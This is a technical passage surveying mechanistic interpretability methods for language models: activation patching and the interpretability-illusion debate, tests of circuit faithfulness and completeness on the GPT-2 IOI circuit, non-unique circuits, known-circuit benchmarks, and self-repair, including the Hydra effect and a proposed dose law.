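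Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and trained a direction so that patching it would shift the model's prediction towards the wrong name. They did this in the ninth layer's MLP block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. An MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, where a fall of 100% would make the two names' logits equal.

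| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activity | −8% | 123.6% |

A disconnected part is harder to define for the residual stream, so they removed whatever the name movers could not read. The effect in the residual stream survives both checks. In the MLP block, the effect mostly disappears when they remove the disconnected part, and replacing the block's entire activity slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the model has learned.

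Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the training method, first object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test is unsound. In the three-unit network, even h₃, the one genuine direction, has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that patching h₃ without this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test.

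That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to unit length, as the standard patching formula requires, patching along it moves the output to 5. Patching along the mixed direction also moves the output to 5, because both directions leave the same remainder, so the test can't distinguish a genuine direction from a spurious one in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activity from separate components.

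Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure because several components usually share a signal, and three with an effect of this size would change the answer. A second experiment, on factual recall, seems easier to dispute because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and may only produce one particular answer.

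The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they too found that the MLP block carries hardly any information about name position. They regard a direction that works through a dormant route as a discovery about the network's geometry. That view is reasonable for studying how the network could behave, but it doesn't mean that the network's normal predictions depend on that direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) treats the effect as established but its frequency as disputed.

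Replacing the whole component is a useful check because it doesn't activate dormant directions, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so a learned patch can overstate what a genuine direction normally does.

### What a patching result licenses

If noising a whole component lowers the score, the score on these prompts depends on something the component does differently on the altered prompts. If denoising raises both the score and the right name's logit, the component's clean activity is enough to restore some of the behaviour. Neither result shows that the component is the only route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts a successful patch as evidence of a sufficient means of control, not a necessary one, and recommends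 testing in both directions. For a learned direction, the researcher also needs to show that the effect remains when the disconnected part is removed and that replacing the whole component has a similar effect.

A negative result supports a narrower conclusion. When noising has no effect, the component may be idle, have a substitute, or contribute the same thing on both prompts. When denoising has no effect, the component may depend on others that are still altered. Even two negative results don't prove that a component is idle. In the toy model, noising b leaves the score at 3, so the answer stays right, and denoising b alone raises the score from 0 to 2, just short of the score required for a right answer. A researcher who recorded only whether the answer was right would see no effect in either direction, although noising b and c together makes the answer wrong.

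## Keeping only the proposed parts: tests of circuits

Ablation and patching usually change a few components and leave the rest of the model running. To test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers instead ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. As the toy model showed, a proposed circuit can pass this test even if it leaves out a redundant part or includes an idle one, so researchers use further tests to detect both faults.

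### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria along with their IOI circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(S) is the average score when only the parts in S run normally and the rest are ablated. M \ K is the model without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** removing parts of the circuit has about the same result in the circuit as in the model. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
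- **Minimality:** every part v of the circuit matters in some situation. For each v there is a set K of other circuit parts such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Later work often tests completeness only for K = C, by checking whether removing the whole circuit does as much damage as ablating everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a measure of this kind "kill" in *Slaying the Hydra*.

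Faithfulness is now usually a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. It can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

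The table applies these tests to the toy model, with removed parts set to zero.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Largest incompleteness score | Parts that fail minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b, c} | 2/3 | 1 | none |
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 | none |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | none |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 0 | d |

The circuit {a, b} fails completeness because removing b lowers the circuit's score to 1 but leaves the model's at 3. Only {a, b, c} passes all three tests. It passes minimality because removing b lowers the score once c is gone, although removing b alone does not. A stricter rule, under which removing any single part must lower the score, would reject {a, b, c} and accept {a, b}. In a model with redundant parts, the smallest circuit that works is therefore incomplete.

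"Sufficiency" sometimes refers to a weaker test. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They replaced the proposed components' activity with the activity the same components had on "The keys to the cabinet", and measured how far the model's preference moved towards "are". By this measure, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. But the rest of the model was still running, so the experiment doesn't show that these 19 components could produce the right verb by themselves.

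### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by working backwards through GPT-2 small. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. On the standard prompt, where "John" occurs twice and "Mary" is the right answer, they have these roles:

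| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
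| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

They checked many of these roles separately. To test the name movers, for example, they multiplied the model's early representation of a name by each head's value and output matrices. For all three heads, the five tokens that the result promoted most included that name in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

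"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar prompts that contained three different names. Ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) prompts all repeat one name, so an average over them would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice. The mean logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.10 for the circuit, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

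The 87% applies only to the heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first. The 26 heads therefore do most of what all 144 heads do, but only when the MLP blocks are running.

Faithfulness also failed to distinguish this circuit from a worse one. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads among others, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The first tests of completeness did separate the two. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the simpler circuit's score fell far more than the model's, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model. They then built sets one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, and found some whose removal made the 26-head circuit and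 the model differ by up to 3.09. The simpler circuit did about as badly. The 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so good results on a few random ones were weak evidence of completeness.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some only narrowly. Each changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K. The circuit is faithful and has no clearly idle heads, but it is incomplete.

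### What replaces the rest of the model

A test of faithfulness replaces the values of almost all components, while a removal test replaces only a few, so the choice of replacement values should matter more when testing faithfulness. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found this in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. When he removed the components that contributed most to a prediction, replacing their values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs gave results within seven percentage points of each other. The choice mattered far more when he kept a small set of components and replaced the rest.

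Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, faced the same problem in a larger circuit. They gave models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and a final sentence to label. In their account, about 20 heads store the class of each example at its label. About 90 later heads attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the final sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

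When only selected heads were kept, the result depended greatly on the reference value used for the others. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the score, and keeping 189 gave a higher score than the intact model. The circuit's large size is expected, because no single head directly added more than 0.2 to the score, while a typical answer needed about 1.3.

A circuit that outperforms the model is not a more accurate account of it. Such a circuit may leave out some of the opposition, and removing the brake heads alone nearly tripled the score. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary measures. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of the model's connections, then

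CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high for any circuit that performs well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's score is from the full model's score of 1, so 1.2 is as wrong as 0.8. CMD is therefore better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes. Both measures cover a range of circuit sizes, so a method can't gain from a convenient choice of size.

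The result also depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Many methods select individual connections, but the test often keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore look faithful because of connections the method did not select. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers six measures of circuit quality, partly because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

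### Small necessary sets and large sufficient ones

The parts whose removal destroys a behaviour may be far fewer than the parts needed to produce it. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested whether models predict a living agent or an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". Their score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

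They ranked the connections in four models with EAP-IG and kept adding them until faithfulness reached 85%. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. But removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. Removing other sets of 20 had no comparable effect. When they deleted the 20 connections or the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong replacement.

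This is good evidence that the 20 connections are necessary, but they may also be necessary for many other tasks. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, which many predictions probably depend on. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block was the only one whose removal alone seriously harmed IOI. Punzo and colleagues compared the 20 connections with other connections, which doesn't show whether removing the 20 would harm unrelated tasks.

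Oskin found the opposite pattern, with a sufficient set smaller than the necessary one. He divided his model into 46,080 components, each either an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. For a typical confident prediction, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to the logit, and removing the top 13 changed the prediction. But he could keep just eight components at the position of the prediction, zero all the others there, and still get the same token.

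He found these sets by search. The search starts from the components whose removal changes the prediction and adds others that supply them with input until the model predicts the right token again. It then drops every component it can without losing that prediction. Of 150 predictions, 12% were right even with no components kept, so he excluded them. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest. The eight components with the largest contributions reproduced only 7% of these predictions, and eight random components reproduced none.

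Eight components can be enough even though 13 are necessary, because the 13 are necessary only as a group, not individually. Zeroing the other components also removes everything that lowers the token's score, and in this model those opposing contributions totaled about twenty times the net contribution. A few components can therefore produce the prediction when the rest are zeroed, even if they could not do so in the full model.

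A search that is given the right answer might find sets that work by accident, since there are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080. Oskin's best check was to keep only the components in each set in a different context, where the model normally predicts another token. The model produced the original token only 7% of the time, so most sets do not simply force one token. The test is still limited because the rest of the text was processed normally and success required only that the same token rank first, even if its probability changed.

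### Other prompts and other tasks

A circuit that explains a task should be consistent, meaning most of the task's prompts rely on the same parts, and specific, meaning unrelated tasks don't depend on it as much. Li and Subramani tested both properties by removing circuits. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score for at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts.

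The specificity gap is the extra accuracy that a task loses, on average, when they remove its own circuit instead of another task's.

| Circuits of | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
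| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. With either method, circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not very specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. This makes sense if different prompts use different neurons in the same MLP block. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

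In the toy model, the circuit for the original task is {a, b, c}, and the circuit for the second task, whose score is a + e, is {a, e}. Removing either circuit breaks both tasks, so sharing only a is enough to make the gap in accuracy zero. The real circuits seem to behave similarly. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Across the models, removing the parts that two tasks' circuits shared usually did more damage than removing the parts that belonged to only one. Addition was the exception. Removing the parts found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

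Li and Subramani suggest that this sharing may be a real property of models rather than a fault in the methods, because general-purpose parts could help a model generalise. This is plausible, but it doesn't help someone who wants to remove one ability and keep the rest.

Their other result is harder to explain in this way. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Overlap here is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

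A single faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the connections each time.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
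|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task and judged the circuit by faithfulness alone would still conclude that the model handles it in one way.

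Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither circuit did. These figures may overstate the differences, because any shortfall larger than the estimated sampling noise counted as a failure. But some shortfalls were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

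Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits also transferred unevenly. Most of them still worked with sentences from another dataset or with names in place of common nouns. When both changed, the circuits' accuracy was between 5% and 52%, while the full models' accuracy was between 84% and 94%. The models evidently have ways of handling animacy that these circuits leave out.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

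More than one circuit can pass the tests, even when the model, task and prompts are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible sub-network by itself.

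Eighty-five sub-networks gave the right answer every time. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates that were consistent with the activity of its neurons. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of combinations of circuit and interpretation from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

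The 85 circuits were tested only for faithfulness, so they may include many that differ only in parts that don't affect the output. Tests of completeness and minimality would probably reject many of them. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. They accept that very small networks may be a poor guide to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

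There is some evidence that non-uniqueness persists. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong when two circuits in a language model are both faithful but share few connections. Oskin's searches found something close to this. When he started from random components, the search usually found a sufficient set, but its average overlap with the original set was only 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so whether a circuit has alternatives may depend on the replacement value too.

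One reply is that different circuits may carry out the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of unrelated tokens. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens, ran each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits. Although the circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, which would normally suggest different mechanisms, connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the other. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most token groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also found different circuits that worked equally well.

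This result is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They checked by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The same tests found two mechanisms in these models.

Their conclusion is compatible with the results of Rai and colleagues, who also included a task of continuing repeated sequences. On that task, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions. The failures came mostly from IOI and the box questions. Testing two circuits on each other's prompts therefore seems a better way to judge whether they share a mechanism than comparing their parts.

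But knowing the mechanism doesn't settle which parts carry the model's predictions. In the toy model, one could call {a, b} and {a, c} two versions of one mechanism, but neither includes every part that can produce the answer. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model's behavior. That holds for predicting behavior on normal inputs, but control can fail if the explanation leaves out another route to the answer.

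### Models whose circuits are known

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so benchmarks use artificial transformers whose correct circuits are known. Researchers first write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. These look unlike the weights of an ordinary model, so researchers then train a new transformer to carry out the same steps in the same places, with more realistic weights.

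*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 such models. On them, EAP-IG found the true circuits about as well as ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect of each removal.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model to solve IOI with a known circuit. They scored methods by the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, exact patching had the best CMD of any method, 0.02, where zero is perfect.

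The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. Even so, the results show that a method can find highly faithful circuits in one model and rank a known circuit's connections badly in another. One likely reason is that the effects of patching connections one at a time poorly predict the effect of ablating many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has since reported notable gains from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

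*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests faithfulness more directly, on models from InterpBench. It reports running four discovery methods 30 times on each task and comparing circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the circuit that was further from the true one scored higher on faithfulness, so a researcher who relied on that score would have rejected a better circuit that the method had already found. The frequency and severity of these errors depended on the type of ablation.

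The models in these benchmarks are very small and each carries out a single algorithm, so they can't be used to test whether a method separates one task's circuit from another's. Many compiled models may also be easier to analyze than real ones because, unlike GPT-2 small, they have no interactions between components. A method may therefore pass these benchmarks and still miss redundant parts in a language model, although failing them would indicate a serious problem.

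### What a passed test shows

| Test passed | What follows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit can produce the behaviour on these prompts, given these replacement values | The full model relies on other parts as well, or instead |
| Removing the circuit ends the behaviour | The behaviour depends on something in the circuit | The circuit contains idle parts, or could not produce the behaviour alone |
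| Completeness for every subset | The circuit and the full model respond alike to the loss of any circuit parts | The circuit contains idle parts |
| Minimality | Each part affects the circuit's score, at least when certain others are missing | The circuit leaves out parts that the model uses |
| Specificity | The task depends more on this circuit than on other tasks' circuits | The circuit is not sufficient |
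| Transfer to new prompts | The circuit also produces the behaviour on those prompts | The circuit combines several mechanisms |

Completeness is the hardest of these criteria to establish, because it must hold for every subset of the circuit, and the number of subsets doubles with each part added. In practice, a circuit passes only until someone finds a subset that fails the test, as Wang and colleagues did for their own circuit.

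## When the rest of the model compensates for what was removed

GPT-2 small can lose all three of its name movers and still do indirect object identification (IOI) almost as well. Wang and colleagues noticed while building their circuit that the eight backup name movers then do more of the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference in favour of the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

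By this removal test, the name movers account for only 0.28 of the 2.57. But removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing a component that contributes heavily to a prediction can therefore have little effect, because later components respond when it is missing. Researchers disagree about whether this response, called self-repair, repairs anything.

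### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit without passing through later layers. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and recomputes everything after it.

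They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. Two kinds of change made up for the loss:

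- A later attention layer contributed more. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the right token. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.
- Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the predicted token's logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the original lowering "erasure".

Erasure and backup can look identical in a removal test. Suppose one part adds x to a score. In erasure, a later part cancels this by adding −x, and removing the first part also removes the −x, so the score doesn't change. In backup, the later part normally adds 0 but adds x once the first part is gone, so the score again stays the same. The difference is that the two parts together contribute x to the score throughout in the backup case and nothing in the erasure case.

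In Chinchilla, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backups in GPT-2. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so it would favour models with substitute components. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work when that happens.

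### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models.

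One cause was layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. The output of a head that helps the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing the head makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose a logit of 10 includes 0.5 from one head, and removing that head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed its output.

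Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They regard the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. This compensation depended on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Normalisation amplified the other contributions on 91% of these tokens when the replacement values were resampled, and on all of them when the values were zeros.

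Another cause was the erasure McGrath and colleagues found, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3x, because the neuron's −0.7x disappears too. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the single most important neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

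These two causes left much unexplained. Self-repair after removing the same head varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Rushing and Nanda also speculated about why backups exist. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, many layers each refine a running guess, and a head acts only if the task still needs doing. The backup name movers fit this fairly well. They copy names in other kinds of text, and they began to do so on IOI when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, didn't seem to be repaired in this way, so the hypothesis can't explain every case.

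### The dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components partly counteract an important signal even in the intact model. Ablation removes the signal, so the counteracting effect shrinks too. This looks like repair to an experimenter who sees only the ablated model.

A single ablation gives only one comparison, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. Both may end up at the same value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees.

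Four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The score was the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried much of the signal. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the partner statement lowered the score by 53% to 57%. This replacement inserts the opposite signal, so removing the core's signal would presumably lower the score less.

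The dose says how much of the signal is present. If the experimenter sets a core neuron to the value v, then

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner. Suppose its normal value is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

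| Value the experimenter sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

The last row is an ordinary zero ablation. On the true statement, it pushes harder towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

Other ablations also have doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Replacing the neuron's value with its average gives a dose near 0 on average if the data contain equally many true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be large when a pair differs only slightly. In these models it reached 5.1 in either direction. Replacing the value with one from a random statement in a balanced set gives roughly no change or roughly a full swap, with about equal probability. Some of the noise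 in earlier studies may therefore have come from doses that varied from prompt to prompt.

### The dose law

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributes at each dose. They set the core to the same dose on both statements, replaced the later component's activity with its activity on the partner statement, and recorded how far the score fell. A positive contribution means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found approximately

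E = own + gain × dose

Here E is the component's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and the gain is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight, and one with a positive gain a relay.

A neuron in Mistral's last layers shows how this works. On true statements its own contribution is −0.404 and its gain is −0.399.

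| Dose | Contribution from the law | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (full swap) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| −5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 |

In the intact model, the neuron pushes against the right verdict. As the core's signal weakens and then reverses, the neuron pushes against that verdict less and then starts to support it. Beyond −1, the core has values that no real statement produces, and the response eventually levels off. Ahmad and colleagues therefore limit their claim about the law to the range between −1 and +1.

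They tested 81 components that the core could influence, mostly single neurons, plus some directions in attention heads and MLP blocks. They chose these from the weights alone, looking for components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Sixty-eight had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven others had gains indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

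The 68 components are often presented as the main result, but they passed a test for a slope, not for a straight line. The evidence for a straight line comes from a separate check, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted each component at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then measured it at −½ and +½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a component's range.

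Those doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve would do reasonably well. A curve with a quadratic term had about one sixth of the line's squared error, and joining the neighbouring measurements had about one quarter. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test does not single out a straight line. But adding the quadratic term barely changed the gains, so the line seems a fair summary of how strongly each component responds.

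The smoothness is also weaker evidence against a switch than it may seem, because each measurement is an average over several hundred pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require plots for single pairs.

Two further results suggest that the gains reflect something about the models and not just the experiment. The strength of a component's gain correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), although this alignment doesn't predict the gain's sign and correlated about as strongly with the component's effect in the intact model. The main counterweights also responded the same way in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

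### The law on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. The core was two of the three name movers, both in the tenth layer. A change to the core can affect the circuit's ten heads in later layers. The law held for seven of these, all with negative gains: five backups, the third name mover and one of the negative name movers.

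One negative name mover dominated, with a gain of −0.886, while the largest gain of any backup was −0.127. The other negative name mover had a curved response, but the curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues set the dominant head together with the core. This suggests that the other head had been responding through the dominant one.

The control heads were those in the core's layer or earlier, which the core cannot influence. None passed the test. But the control depends heavily on the measurement from the intact model. Without it, one control head passed and two of the seven heads failed.

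### Where the accounts conflict

Rushing and Nanda had already described neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same behavior, but they treat it as the general case and give it a measurable strength.

The disagreement about normalisation is smaller than it looks. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in three prominent counterweights, compared with the earlier estimate of 30%. But their experiments replace a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, whereas deleting a signal usually does. They accept that rescaling causes some self-repair after a deletion. It doesn't seem to be the main cause for the backup heads, whose importance still grew about 80% as much when Gong and colleagues kept the scaling fixed.

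It is harder to say whether "standing opposition" describes a backup. The term fits the Mistral neuron well. Under the law, the neuron contributes −0.40 at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is gone but not reversed. Removing the signal has released about half of the neuron's opposition, but the neuron supports the right verdict only once the core is pushing towards the wrong one.

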